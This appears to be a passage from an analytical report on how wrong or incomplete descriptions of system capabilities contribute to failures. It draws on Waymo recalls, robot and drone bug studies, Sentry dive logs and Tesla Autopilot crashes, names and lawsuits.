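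The construction-zone recall involved failures in both sign recognition and mapping. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars did not recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into the works. The highway authorities had planned these closures, so Waymo could have added them to its map. A correct map would very probably have kept the cars out.

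On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had not recognised the construction zone, or both. If a car swerved into a coned-off lane to avoid something its software rated as more dangerous, a complete environment model would not have stopped it. The remedy addressed both possibilities by improving recognition of construction zones, giving higher priority to avoiding them and slowing the car whenever it might be in one.

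Press reports give a less detailed account of the November recalls. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again combines a failure of detection with a failure of response. The other recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view. Presumably the software then stopped applying the instruction, which a human driver would have remembered. If that is right, the environment model was incomplete because it did not retain a fact that the sensors could no longer confirm.

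In these filings, Waymo attributed only the Phoenix ramp closures to a failure of recognition alone. In most of the other events, the software detected the object but then predicted its movement wrongly, misjudged its importance or chose the wrong response.

### Narrowing the scope instead of improving the skill

Within hours of the flood, Waymo changed what the filing calls the "approved scope of operation" of its cars, using weather-related controls and new maps to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This corrected the capability description by removing a condition that the cars could not handle, but it did not make them any better at handling floodwater.

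This is a sensible first step because it can take effect at once, before anyone has found the cause. The capability description was also a contributing cause, since the car would not have been on that road if the approved scope had excluded it. But in a letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA called the change interim, marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report.

Restricting where a car drives also requires a model of the environment. Freeways are simple to avoid because the car's map shows them, but avoiding floods requires predicting where water will collect. If the forecast is poor or the map is outdated, the car can still encounter floodwater that it can't handle adequately.

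Waymo restricted freeway driving in April 2026 after the Phoenix events, and lifted the restriction once it had introduced measures to make its cars more aware of closures. The Bay Area events followed, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again in May. In the 17 June version of the construction-zone report, Waymo only outlined the remedy and promised an update once it was in place. The July amendment records that software updates began on 16 June and that cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

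Waymo has not always agreed to limit where and when its cars operate. Officials in Austin asked it to keep its cars away from schools while students were arriving and leaving. Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that Waymo declined and continued to operate there. The restriction would have been easy to define, because the district knows where its schools are and when its buses run. It would also have guarded against school bus passes whose causes the software fix did not address. In at least one case, a remote assistance worker in Michigan had misidentified a school bus (Wilson, 2026).

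### Problems that returned after a fix

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, based on the recall documents. According to Wilkins, Waymo had released another software fix on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three days later three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

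It is unclear how much the June remedy achieved. The spring filing describes 13 events and the autumn one 11, but neither the filings nor the press reports give the number of closed lanes that the cars passed correctly. With a larger fleet, a similar number of incursions could mean that each car had become better at avoiding them. Incursions continued after the remedy, but the figures do not show whether the old fault remained or the cars had met a kind of closure that the update did not cover.

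The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for self-driving cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, effective 11 November. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, the Associated Press reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The DMV cited three cars that entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November and one that tried to get past highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 the next day. The patrol was running a traffic break, in which police vehicles slow all the traffic behind them. Rivers writes that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

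Here the DMV narrowed a company's operational design domain (ODD), using a power it had held for less than seven months. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that under the previous rules the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars were blocking streets and emergency crews in August 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary halving of the fleet. Since 28 April 2026, it has been able to remove a road type, an area, a kind of weather or certain hours from a company's ODD. The company can then ask the DMV to lift the restriction by submitting data on how it has addressed the deficiency.

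Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, although the DMV has no authority outside California. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), which is hard to reconcile with two recalls in six months for driving into closed lanes. The cars had been driving on California's highways for years before Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). That experience had not prepared the software for all the ways road crews close a lane.

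The school bus remedy is also in doubt. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin district listed at least five violations after Waymo had assured it that a fix was in place. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the remedy had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025.

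That is weaker evidence than it seems. The August release had been in wide use for only about two months when Waymo finished replacing it, and nearly a year passed between the replacement and the query. Most incidents could fall in the longer period even if the rate had dropped sharply. Waymo's reply that it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026 is also weak evidence, because a citation requires somebody to record the violation and issue a ticket, and few school buses run in the summer. A more useful figure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a Waymo car drove past, before and after the fix, which Waymo may be able to calculate from its own records.

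Wilson also reports Waymo's argument that the recall process does not suit continuously improved software. The argument has some merit, because a recall treats a defect as having ended on a specific date, while the gate filing claims only a lower likelihood of collisions. But if an update only makes a failure rarer, regulators need to know by how much, and the recall filings do not give those numbers.

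### One condition, many cars

The 13 construction-zone events that Waymo listed in the spring happened on just three days. Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day, and five entered closed ramps in Phoenix on another. Unlike human drivers, who make different mistakes from one another, cars running the same software are likely to all make the same mistake at the same set of cones and to keep making it until somebody intervenes.

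A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars did this at once that requests piled up, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer.

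The procedure for a dark traffic light depended on a member of the remote staff being free to respond, which was nearly always the case. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed this dependence. According to the California State Assembly, the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot, and Waymo has since updated them to handle blackouts better.

Before the new rules, the DMV learned of such stoppages only from social media and news reports. Companies must now report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. They must also state whether several cars from the same manufacturer were stuck at the same time.

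### How a low crash rate fits with recurring gaps

Waymo often answers criticism by pointing to its crash record. Potter gives the company's figures as 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, over the miles its cars drove with no human at the wheel. Write *c* for the number of crashes of a given severity and *m* for the number of miles. The reduction is then

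1 − (*c*_Waymo / *m*_Waymo) ÷ (*c*_human / *m*_human).

The hard part is estimating the human crash rate. Waymo's researchers wrote in 2025 that they calculated it from police crash reports and traffic estimates for the cities where Waymo operates. They adjusted it upwards for unreported injury crashes, weighted it towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and counted crashes regardless of fault.

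This is a reasonable method, though Waymo chose the benchmark and had an interest in the result. The figure for serious crashes is based on few crashes. The California State Assembly counted only seven serious-injury crashes among all the crashes self-driving companies had reported to NHTSA since 2021, so a few more would change the estimate noticeably. The injury figure is based on more data, and an error in the benchmark would have to be very large to cancel an 82 per cent reduction.

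Most of the failures in the later recalls do not appear in these figures. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus behaviour or the closed freeway lanes, and a car that drives past a stop arm without hitting anyone adds to the miles driven but not to the crash count. Luck and the cars' other abilities may both have helped prevent collisions. Waymo notes in its school bus filing that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working as the cars went past.

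Rare situations also have little weight in an average. Suppose that a fleet has 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on ordinary roads, but one mile in 10,000 runs through a situation in which its crash rate is 100 times the human one. Setting the human rate at 1 everywhere, the fleet's overall rate is

0.9999 × 0.18 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.19.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the reduction falls from 82 to 81 per cent, a change nobody would notice in the published figures. The fleet would still be 100 times as dangerous as human drivers to a road worker behind the cones. Nobody has published the real numbers for construction zones.

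The comparison that Waymo's researchers published in 2025 left out freeways, so it cannot establish whether the cars are safe there. Waymo has driven most of its miles on city streets, and that record is good evidence about safety on those streets. It is much weaker evidence about safety on freeways, which Waymo opened to passengers only in November 2025.

Many human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Waymo's safety board considered how often they do so before deciding on the recall, but the filing does not include the figures. Based on the crash data, replacing an average human driver with a Waymo car on a city street probably prevents injuries. The DMV had a narrower decision to make about cars that had repeatedly driven into places where people were working on foot, and those incursions were better evidence for it than the overall crash data.

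## Counts of failure causes in field logs and bug reports

Accident investigations and recall filings show that wrong descriptions contribute to failures, but not how often. Estimating their share requires a collection that covers minor failures as well as major ones and records a cause for each. Researchers have compiled such collections for underwater vehicles, ground robots, drones and self-driving software. Most sort failures by the part of the system that failed, so they give only a rough idea of how many began with a wrong description.

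### The Sentry underwater vehicle

Sentry is a robot that the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution uses for deep-sea surveys. After each dive, its operators write a short account of what they planned, what happened and why the dive ended. Thierauf and Scheutz (2026), in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, used these accounts to classify 445 deployments, from a record covering about 5,400 hours and more than 12,000 km. They counted any departure from the plan as a failure event, even if the vehicle or its operators recovered from it.

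There were no problems on 253 deployments. Another 168 departed from the plan but still completed the mission, and 24 ended in an aborted dive. Thus 192 deployments (43 per cent) had at least one failure event, but 95 per cent of all deployments achieved their main scientific goals. There was roughly one affected deployment per 28 hours of operation and one aborted dive per 225 hours.

Thierauf and Scheutz assigned each failure to hardware, software, the environment or human error. Hardware failures were the most common, but no cause accounted for a majority. The paper does not give the number of failures for each cause, so hardware's share can only be narrowed down to between a quarter and a half.

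Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, did most of the sorting by answering a fixed list of questions about each dive, including whether the mission succeeded, what caused any failure and whether the fault was constant or intermittent. They had to choose exactly one of the four labels for the cause. Their answers fully agreed on 264 of 387 categorisations (68 per cent), and the authors settled the other 123 by hand.

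The models disagreed partly about what counts as a failure. GPT-4o marked some dives as failures that Claude considered successful despite a problem, and Thierauf and Scheutz counted these as failure events. The 43 per cent therefore reflects a broad definition of failure that also covers plans changed because of weather or lack of time. Agreement between the models is only moderate evidence that a label is right, because both read the same short account and could make the same wrong guess if the operator left out the cause. Thierauf and Scheutz report that the overall distribution of causes was similar with either model, but acknowledge that finding a cause usually requires debugging the vehicle.

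On dive 510, Sentry was to survey the water chemistry above a site called Cathedral Hill, following parallel lines 25 metres apart at heights from 5 to 40 metres. A methane sensor mounted outside the hull, on the fitting for the recovery hook, caused strong, uneven drag and made the vehicle hard to control above 0.6 metres per second. Sentry covered all the planned heights, but its tracks wandered considerably. The operators decided to limit the following surveys to 0.6 metres per second.

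Drag grows roughly with the square of speed, so an off-centre sensor pulls a vehicle sideways about four times as hard at 1.2 metres per second as at 0.6. The operators had in effect relied on the description "Sentry can hold a survey line at the planned speed", which lacked a precondition limiting speed when the sensor was attached. They would presumably have gone slower from the start if they had known about this limit, so the incomplete description was a contributing cause.

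None of the four labels captures this. The sensor is hardware, people chose the speed, and the drag came from the water. The software label would also fit, because Thierauf and Scheutz count a poorly tuned control policy as a software failure. Their other examples raise the same difficulty. They classify survey points that did not match the places of interest as human error, and contact with the seabed as environmental, although a better seabed map might have prevented some of those contacts.

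### Older classifications of robot failures

Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, collected 44 representative failures from 13 studies of ground robots in search and rescue and military operations. The average time between failures was 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure. Carlson separated physical failures from human ones and found that the most common physical sources were the control system and the effectors, the parts with which a robot moves or handles things. One recurrent problem was that makers had designed and tested the chassis and effectors for a narrow range of conditions. Under this classification, a track that jams in rubble the makers never considered counts as a physical failure, even though the makers' environment model was also at fault. Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, concentrated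 on physical failures, drawing on 10 studies and 15 robot models, including robots used in the World Trade Center rescue.

*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) reviews 52 studies and combines several earlier classifications. It distinguishes technical failures, in hardware or software, from interaction failures, which arise from uncertainty in dealing with people, other agents or the environment. One of those earlier classifications, by Brooks, includes "incorrect logic" due to bad assumptions or unforeseen conditions. This category comes close to covering wrong descriptions, but Brooks classes it as a software processing failure, which leaves out a false statement in a manual or an operator's mistaken belief.

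Honig and Oron-Gilad would therefore classify a programmer's false assumption about a robot's reach as a technical failure, while Carlson and Murphy would classify it as a human failure because they put errors made during design in that group. Adding counts from the two classifications would make little sense.

### Bugs in robot software

Bug reports provide larger samples and usually include the code that fixed the problem. Many come from the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework for building robot software from ready-made components. Timperley (2024) presents ROBUST, a set of 221 ROS bugs classified by theme. Unusually for this field, one theme covers inaccurate models of the robot or its world. A bug can belong to several themes.

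| Theme | Bugs |
|---|---|
| General programming | 123 |
| Build, deployment and orchestration | 77 |
| Evolution (a component changed and the rest did not) | 37 |
| Run-time configuration | 28 |
| Concurrency | 20 |
| Models | 20 |
| Systems (hardware, firmware, platform) | 8 |

The "Models" theme covers 9 per cent of the bugs. This is probably the most direct published estimate of the share caused by description errors, but it is imprecise. The theme includes faulty conversions, such as from degrees to radians, which can be plain programming errors. It may also leave out some description errors, because a wrong parameter for a robot's size could fall under configuration, and a description that became outdated when somebody replaced the hardware could fall under evolution. If every bug in those two themes were also a description error, and no bug had more than one label, the share would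 rise to 38 per cent.

The figure also depends on which bugs are included in the total. Many bugs stop software from being built or installed, and *The Forgotten Case of the Dependency Bugs* (2020) estimates that up to 15 per cent of reported ROS bugs concern dependencies between software packages. Only 156 of the fixed ROBUST bugs caused failures when the software started or ran. If all 20 "Models" bugs were among them, they would make up 13 per cent of those 156. Timperley chose the systems deliberately and cautions against applying the percentages to robotics in general.

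Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, examined 121 interaction bugs drawn at random from 364 in ten projects, and gave each one a single root cause. Of the 121, 83 arose between software components, 18 involved hardware and 20 involved the environment.

Two of the study's smaller categories, with three bugs each, fit description errors well. Together they make up 5 per cent of the sample. One covers software that does not account for differences between robots. In one case, a robot arm's gripper turned left instead of moving horizontally because the code did not allow for one joint having a different maximum speed from the others. The other category covers unexpected environmental conditions. The "wrong assumption" category has four bugs, but it concerns the data that one program expects from another, such as the format of a timestamp.

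Chen and colleagues classified more description errors under other names. Under "improper collision detection", they listed a bug that could make a robot hit obstacles because its planning model lacked the obstacles' shapes. Under "improper post-processing", they listed a camera's wrong calibration data, which made a flat floor look like a slope. Counting every bug in these two categories would raise the share of description errors to 15 per cent, though some of those bugs are ordinary coding mistakes.

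*Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (Canelas, Fonseca and Schmerl, 2024) gives a better idea of how such errors arise. It identifies 12 categories of misconfiguration, with 50 sub-categories, in 228 questions from a ROS help forum. Existing detection tools did not cover 27 of the sub-categories. ROS components often rely on undocumented assumptions that no program checks, such as assumptions about the height of a camera above the wheels. Developers also entered the wrong wheel radius, left joints out of the file describing the robot, or moved software from a simulator to a real robot without changing its settings. The study included only questions about misconfiguration, so it cannot show what share of all failures these errors cause.

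### Drones and self-driving cars

Wang, Li and colleagues collected 569 bugs from PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source drone autopilots, for *An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021). They judged 168 to be specific to drones and sorted these into eight causes: limits, mathematics, inconsistency between hardware and software, priority, parameters, hardware support, sensor correction and initialisation.

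Several of these categories include wrong capability descriptions. PX4 has 1,306 numerical limits, each describing what a piece of hardware can or should do. In one bug, which Wang and colleagues classified under limits, an actuator's permitted range was −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. This allowed negative thrust, which would crash a fixed-wing drone. In another, classified under inconsistency, a start-up script used the landing detector for the wrong type of drone, so the drone could not take off. In a third, classified under priority, the code processed a sensor's pressure reading before its temperature reading, even though the pressure calculation needs a result from the temperature calculation. This precondition is in the sensor's data sheet but is not apparent from the code.

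*Avis* (2021) sorts 215 bugs from the same two autopilots into four categories, which are semantic, memory, sensor and other. Semantic bugs make the drone behave illogically without a hardware fault, so that category would cover all three of these examples along with many ordinary programming mistakes.

For self-driving cars, *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises two studies. Garcia and colleagues sorted 499 bugs in the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware into 13 root causes, such as algorithm, data and memory. Tang and colleagues sorted 235 bugs in openpilot, driver-assistance software that people install in many models of car. The largest group, 31 per cent, involved the interface with different car models. Some of these bugs were probably wrong descriptions of a particular car, but an interface can fail in many other ways.

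More recent work on Apollo and Autoware focuses on repairs. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) links 2,473 instances of symptoms to types of code change, including 364 to corrections to the flow of data. These counts are useful for building repair tools, but they don't show why the code was wrong. A programmer who changes a braking distance from 30 to 40 metres may be correcting a typing error or a false belief about the car's brakes.

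All the bug studies also miss errors that people corrected without changing code. Sentry's operators dealt with the drag by driving more slowly, so the problem might never have appeared in a bug tracker.

### California's disengagement reports

Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, which are occasions when the safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). They describe the circumstances of each takeover, but the DMV does not intend them for comparing companies. They exclude cars operating under deployment permits, which companies need for commercial service.

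The California DMV has since dropped the requirement to report disengagements. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, partly because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies must instead report when a test driver takes over because of a "system failure", defined as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving.

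This should remove many trivial events, but it may also remove events caused by wrong descriptions. If a car drives towards a closed lane because its designers never considered that arrangement of cones, the software may be working as designed, and the company could reasonably conclude that there was no malfunction to report. Other new requirements may catch some of these events. For example, companies must report hard braking during tests on roads with limits of 35 mph or more, if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second at a rate above 5 metres per second squared. But somebody would still have to find out why the car braked.

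### What a usable category would record

A short record of the description and its consequences would be easier to check than a new "wrong description" label, which would not be enough because people would disagree about when to use it. For Sentry's dive 510, the record might look like this.

| Information | Entry for dive 510 |
|---|---|
| Description relied on | Sentry can hold a survey line at the planned speed |
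| What was true | With the methane sensor attached, control suffers above 0.6 m/s |
| Type of error | Missing precondition |
| Would a correct description have changed the outcome? | Very probably; the operators would have gone slower |
| Other causes | Position of the sensor |
| Correction | Limit of 0.6 m/s on following surveys |
| Earlier uses without failure | Unknown |

Thierauf and Scheutz's classification can already record some of this, because it links each failure to a condition as well as a cause. One such condition is a power channel whose use overloads the rest of the electrical system. A planner could turn that into a rule against switching the channel on. Thierauf and Scheutz left detailed sorting by condition for later work, and they note that dive reports alone often lack the detail it needs.

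The hardest question to answer from a log is whether a corrected description would have changed the outcome. A simulator can help. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes ROCAS, a tool that repeatedly reruns a driving scenario with altered software and physical parameters to narrow down the cause. This only works if somebody can reconstruct the scenario. The paper's own method, for heavy vehicles, uses only the recording of the incident, which is more practical but cannot test the effect of a corrected description.

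Recording more than one cause per failure matters because a single label hides the role of an inaccurate capability description whenever something else also went wrong. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai et al., 2026) proposes listing primary and secondary causes for failures that occur when a general-purpose model controls a new robot. If the gripper slips, the primary cause is physical execution, but a secondary cause may be that the model did not allow for how this gripper makes contact. The paper also proposes a category for failures caused by differences between robot bodies, such as choosing a target that the new robot cannot reach.

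At least two people should fill in each record independently. Three members of Domae's team judged which stage of adapting each of 21 groups of methods to a new robot left the most work, and all three agreed on only 10 groups. Most disagreements were about whether the problem lay in matching the software to the robot or in the physical contact that followed. People sorting failures would probably also find these two hard to tell apart.

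Turning a count of failures into a rate requires the number of earlier uses without failure. A speed limit that held on 1,000 dives and then failed once is much more reliable than one that failed on its first dive, but a list of failures would contain one entry for each.

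## What drivers and operators are told a system can do

Sentry's operators slowed down once they understood how the new sensor affected their vehicle. Most people who supervise an automated system know only its name, some advertising, perhaps the manual, and how well it has worked recently. If these overstate what the system can do, supervisors may watch it less closely and fail to step in when it meets a condition it cannot handle.

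Each step in this explanation needs its own evidence. A survey can show that a system's name misleads people without showing that it changes how they drive. Crash investigators can establish that a driver was not watching the road but still not know why.

Much of the evidence concerns Tesla's Autopilot, which controls the car's speed, keeps its distance from the car ahead and steers it within its lane. Autopilot is a Level 2 system on the six-level scale of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At that level the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, much like the safety driver in Tempe.

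### Three crashes on Autopilot

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a semitrailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had not designed the system to recognise crossing traffic. It told drivers in the owner's manual to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, which traffic joins and leaves by ramps. The NTSB found that the highway at Williston had junctions and private driveways, but that the car's software classed it as a "preferred" road and would have allowed Autopilot to run there at up to 90 mph. The software therefore allowed Autopilot on a road that didn't fit the manual's description, and drivers spend far more time using the software than reading the manual.

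The driver used Autopilot for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. The dashboard displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times, and the system detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. He had very probably seen the instruction, and seems to have complied just long enough to clear each warning. The NTSB concluded that he relied too much on the automation and did not understand its limits. It could not determine why he was not watching the road, but in its statement of probable cause it attributed his inattention to overreliance, an inference from how he used the system. It also cited the truck driver's failure to give way as a cause of the crash.

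The driver who died in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018 probably understood the limits better. Autopilot steered his car out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the freeway and an exit, where the lane lines had faded. It no longer detected a car ahead, so it accelerated, and 5.9 seconds after the steering began, the car hit the end of a barrier at 70.8 mph. A game was open on the driver's phone. The NTSB described him as familiar with both the system and the road, and documents it released in 2020 record his earlier complaint that the car had steered towards the same barrier. A more accurate manual would probably not have helped him, though a working crash cushion probably would have. An earlier collision had crushed the cushion, and the state had not yet repaired it.

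The third crash, in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019, closely resembled the first. A Model 3 doing 69 mph hit a semitrailer crossing a highway, and the car's driver died. In *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the NTSB again blamed the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot. According to Overdrive's *Tesla sedan's Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash*, the car driver had switched Autopilot on only about 10 seconds before impact. That left him very little time to become complacent, unless he already trusted the system from earlier trips.

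| Crash | Road | Time from last recorded driver input to impact | Would a block based on road type have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | Highway with junctions and driveways | 1 minute 51 seconds | Yes |
| Mountain View | Freeway with faded lane lines | About 6 seconds | No |
| Delray Beach | Highway with driveways | Just under 8 seconds | Yes |

Autopilot monitored attention by measuring the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, which is a poor indicator of where the driver is looking. Above 45 mph, the Williston car gave its first warning after 1 to 5 minutes without hands on the wheel. Tesla later shortened the intervals, but in 2020 a car at 90 mph still travelled for 10 seconds, or a quarter of a mile, before giving a warning. European rules required a warning after 15 seconds at most. None of these limits would have produced a warning in time at Mountain View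 or Delray Beach.

The NTSB cites an experiment by NHTSA in which drivers stayed more attentive when a prompt came after 2 seconds of disengagement instead of 7. Warnings that combined a visual signal with sound or vibration were also better than a single signal at getting drivers to take back control.

In 2017 the NTSB recommended that manufacturers limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they had designed them for. Five manufacturers described what they were doing about it, but Tesla did not respond. Tesla told investigators that ODD limits did not apply to Autopilot "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment", and that an attentive driver could use it safely even on undivided roads. This appears to conflict with the manual. The NTSB argued that a system that depends on drivers always being attentive and well informed is "designed to fail", because misuse is foreseeable.

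The NTSB also criticised NHTSA for declining to develop a way to check that manufacturers enforce the limits they set for their own systems. The NTSB thought such checks might have prevented the Delray Beach crash.

### The 2023 recall

In December 2023, after an NHTSA defect investigation lasting more than two years, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but released a software update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks on drivers who used automatic steering away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

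When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It excluded about half, for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault, and sorted the remaining 467. In 211 of those, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Many of those drivers presumably thought the system was still on, which is a different error from overestimating what it can do.

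NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and thought the name might contribute to it. But the agency could not use its crash data to separate the effect of the name from the effects of weak driver monitoring or months of trouble-free driving. It also opened a review of the remedial update, because crashes had continued after it and owners could decline or reverse part of it.

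### What names and instructions change

In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers. The institute gave them the names of five Level 2 systems, without the makers' names or any description, and asked what would be safe to do while using each one. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other four names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPILOT Assist". Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, against 3 per cent for the others.

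This is good evidence that the name is associated with a false belief, but weaker evidence that the word itself creates the belief, because many respondents must have recognised Tesla's product and heard claims about it.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety avoided that problem in 2020 by using invented names. It introduced 90 people to the same Level 2 system. One group heard it called "AutonoDrive" and got a briefing that stressed its abilities, while the other heard it called "DriveAssist" and got a briefing that stressed its limits. The AutonoDrive group was more likely to overestimate the system. Because the name and the briefing changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

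Owners can also hold false beliefs after long experience. In 2022 IIHS reported on about 600 regular users of three systems. Among users of Cadillac's Super Cruise, 53 per cent were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42 per cent for Autopilot and 12 per cent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. If names were the main influence, Autopilot would probably have come first. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, which may persuade users more than a system's name does. The three groups of owners may also have differed before they bought their cars.

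Studies of behaviour suggest that experience with a system matters too. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent 20 volunteers cars for a month. Half the cars were Volvos with a Level 2 system called Pilot Assist. By the end, the Volvo drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, although the system's name had not changed. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without the system. A separate MIT study of 290 occasions when Tesla drivers switched Autopilot off found that they looked away from the road more before switching it off than afterwards. Drivers may choose to switch off when the road demands more attention, so this comparison probably exaggerates Autopilot's effect.

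These studies support the claims that a system's name influences what people believe about it and that using the system changes how they watch the road. None of the studies measured crashes, so we can only guess whether a different name would have prevented any particular crash.

### The names and the warnings in court

The California DMV decided that Tesla's terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had also advertised a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although its cars could not drive themselves.

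Tesla argued in 2024 that its disclosures told drivers to supervise the car, and that "capability" referred to what later software would do, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). If "capability" refers to later software, it doesn't tell drivers what the car can do today, which is what they need to know.

On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By then Tesla was suing to overturn the decision. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) quotes Tesla's claim that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that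 they do not make the car autonomous. Tesla also complained that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses and had relied almost entirely on one law professor. That criticism of the hearing is reasonable, but the 2019 IIHS survey supplies some of the missing evidence about "Autopilot".

A separate attempt by customers to sue as a group failed in October 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that a federal appeals court found no proof that the customers had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The court did not decide whether the statement misled those who did see it.

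On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while reaching for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked vehicle, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a Miami jury put 67 per cent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share came to $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, with its latest update dated 9 July.

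The plaintiffs argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on that road, monitored the driver with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), four business groups replied that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. They added that braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions. But the NTSB noted that the 2018 Cadillac CT6 already tracked the driver's head with a camera, and that Level 2 systems could already identify the type of road they were on.

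McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. If Autopilot had been blocked, he would have had to steer and brake himself, and he might then have left the phone on the floor, but nobody can know. The verdict decides who should pay, at least until the appeal, but it is weak evidence of what he would have done without Autopilot.

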